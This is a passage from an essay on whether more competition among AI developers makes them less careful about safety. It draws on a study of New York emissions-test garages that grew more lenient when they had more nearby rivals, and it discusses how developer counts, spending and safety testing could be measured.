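Careless vehicle inspections benefit the customer but harm the public. New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excessive emissions and fixes the price of a test. Garages therefore can't compete for drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage that lost a customer could also lose repair work worth far more than the test.

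Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the location and the car's model, age and mileage. This increase is small in absolute terms, but only 7% of cars failed, so each competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

Bennett and colleagues could not assign competitors at random, so garages in busy areas might differ in other ways. For example, mechanics who work near each other might share tricks. But facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a university, have no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours.

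The results for older cars are stronger evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which stay incomplete until the car has been driven more. The state allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars up to model year 2000, but only one on later models. Each competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars, whose faults were easier to hide, but had almost no effect for the newer ones. A rule that made cheating harder removed most of the link between rivalry and leniency without changing the number of firms. A safety test that AI developers couldn't easily manipulate might do the same, though a car inspection is much simpler than any test that could establish whether an advanced AI is safe.

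Pass rates rose with the number of competitors a garage had, up to about six, and the first competitor had roughly three times the average effect. The estimates for larger numbers are too imprecise to show whether the effect levels off. Similarly, in Polborn's model, when firms lose nothing themselves in a catastrophe, each entrant makes the others more reckless, but by less than the one before. The garages had little to lose from the pollution they allowed, and the risk of punishment was low. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, affecting about 1.5% of facilities in total. We therefore can't tell from this study whether entry would make firms more careful if their owners expected to suffer badly from their own mistakes.

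Competition affected new garages most. Each competitor raised the pass rate of a garage in its first year by 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for an established one. New garages were about one percentage point stricter than established ones when they had no competitors nearby, but more lenient when they had five or more. They needed customers quickly, since about three quarters of them closed within two years, and they couldn't attract customers with low prices. A new AI developer can cut its prices, so it may have less need to compete by relaxing its safeguards.

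The number of cars to be tested also doesn't depend on the number of garages, so a new garage raises pollution only by making garages more lenient, whereas a new AI developer adds another system that could cause a disaster. If the developers' failures were independent, the increase in leniency would therefore understate the increase in aggregate risk.

Carmakers are closer to AI developers than garages are, because they design the product that has to pass the test. Volkswagen installed devices in its cars that could detect when a test was under way and change how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that looked for cheating across the industry using data on actual emissions, and linked cheating to fiercer competition. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the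 number of similar cars available to buyers. The second measure reflects how easily customers can switch rather than the number of carmakers.

### Counting AI developers and their spending

Even the number of rivals is hard to establish for AI. One common method adjusts for firms' unequal sizes by dividing 1 by the sum of their squared market shares. Four equal firms count as four, but if one firm has 97% of the market and three others have 1% each, they count as little more than one. Menlo Ventures' figures imply the equivalent of about 2.4 equal firms in the market for direct access to AI models. For the platforms that companies use to build AI agents, Marshall's figures imply between four and six, depending on how the smaller suppliers divide the rest of the market. A new supplier of agent platforms might therefore add a rival in that market but not in the market for model access.

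Market shares also leave out developers that have no product yet, even though these firms could win a race to some future level of capability.

Effort is no easier to measure, because the largest published sums usually cover data centres, and much of that money isn't spent on developing models. Data centres also serve customers and run other software, and they can be rented to others if their owner gives up on AI. The same chips may also be counted twice, first in the capital spending of the company that buys them and again in the computing bill of the developer that rents them. To test contest theory, we would need each developer's spending on research, training runs and staff, without the cost of serving existing customers.

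Even if we had those figures and they showed both more developers and more spending by each, they wouldn't contradict the prediction that entry lowers spending per firm, because the market has grown by far more than enough to offset the fall. Firms also respond to the future revenue they expect, which nobody observes. A researcher who underestimated the growth in that expected revenue by a fifth would conclude that the fourth firm's entry had raised spending per firm when it had lowered it.

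The causes of entry can also change developers' behaviour directly. As in the model with entry costs, a larger expected prize attracts new developers and makes existing ones spend more. A technical advance that makes AI easier to build can attract entrants and change how much safety work each system needs. In both cases, the number of developers and their behaviour would change together even if neither affected the other.

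Recklessness is harder still to observe, because developers seldom disclose what they spend on safety. Even published budgets wouldn't be enough to measure it, since a developer could double its safety budget and still become more reckless if its systems grew more dangerous faster than its safety methods improved. Structural biologists have an archive that scores every team's work in the same way, but no comparable score exists for the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe.

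### Data that could isolate the effect of one more developer

The most useful event would be a change in the number of developers that had nothing to do with the prospects of AI, such as a court barring one developer from a market or a dispute between founders shutting one down. Researchers could then compare the rival products that had competed most closely with that developer's against the same rivals' other products. If the developer had sold mainly coding tools, and its rivals began to test their coding tools for longer but not their other products, its departure would be a likely cause. Bennett and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared garages that had customers to lose with facilities that had none.

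For each release, researchers would need to know when training ended, how long testing lasted, which problems the tests found and whether the developer fixed them before launch. They would also need to know how far ahead of or behind its rivals the developer was at the time, because in the race model a close rival affects safety more than a distant one. Developers might give these records to a regulator or a trusted research group even if they refused to publish them.

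Small samples would remain a problem. Suppose that testing periods typically vary by 30 days around their average and that one more rival shortens them by 10 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, a study would need about 140 releases with the extra rival and 140 without it. Researchers who studied only the largest models would wait many years for that many releases. Including smaller models and updates would shorten the wait, but competition might affect testing of those releases differently.

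A quicker method would be a survey experiment. Researchers could ask staff at AI companies how long they would test a given system, after randomly telling each person that one, two or four other developers were about to release something similar. This would directly test the effect of the number of rivals, whereas Hill and Stein's survey varied only the chance that a rival existed. However, staff would be reporting what they expect to do, which may differ from what their employers would allow, and they might be reluctant to admit that they would cut corners.

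None of this would be enough to measure aggregate risk, which also depends on how often different developers' systems fail together. Evaluators could study this now by running the same tests on every major system and recording which systems fail the same tasks. Such tests could narrow the range of estimates but not settle the question, because ordinary failures may overlap more or less than catastrophic ones.
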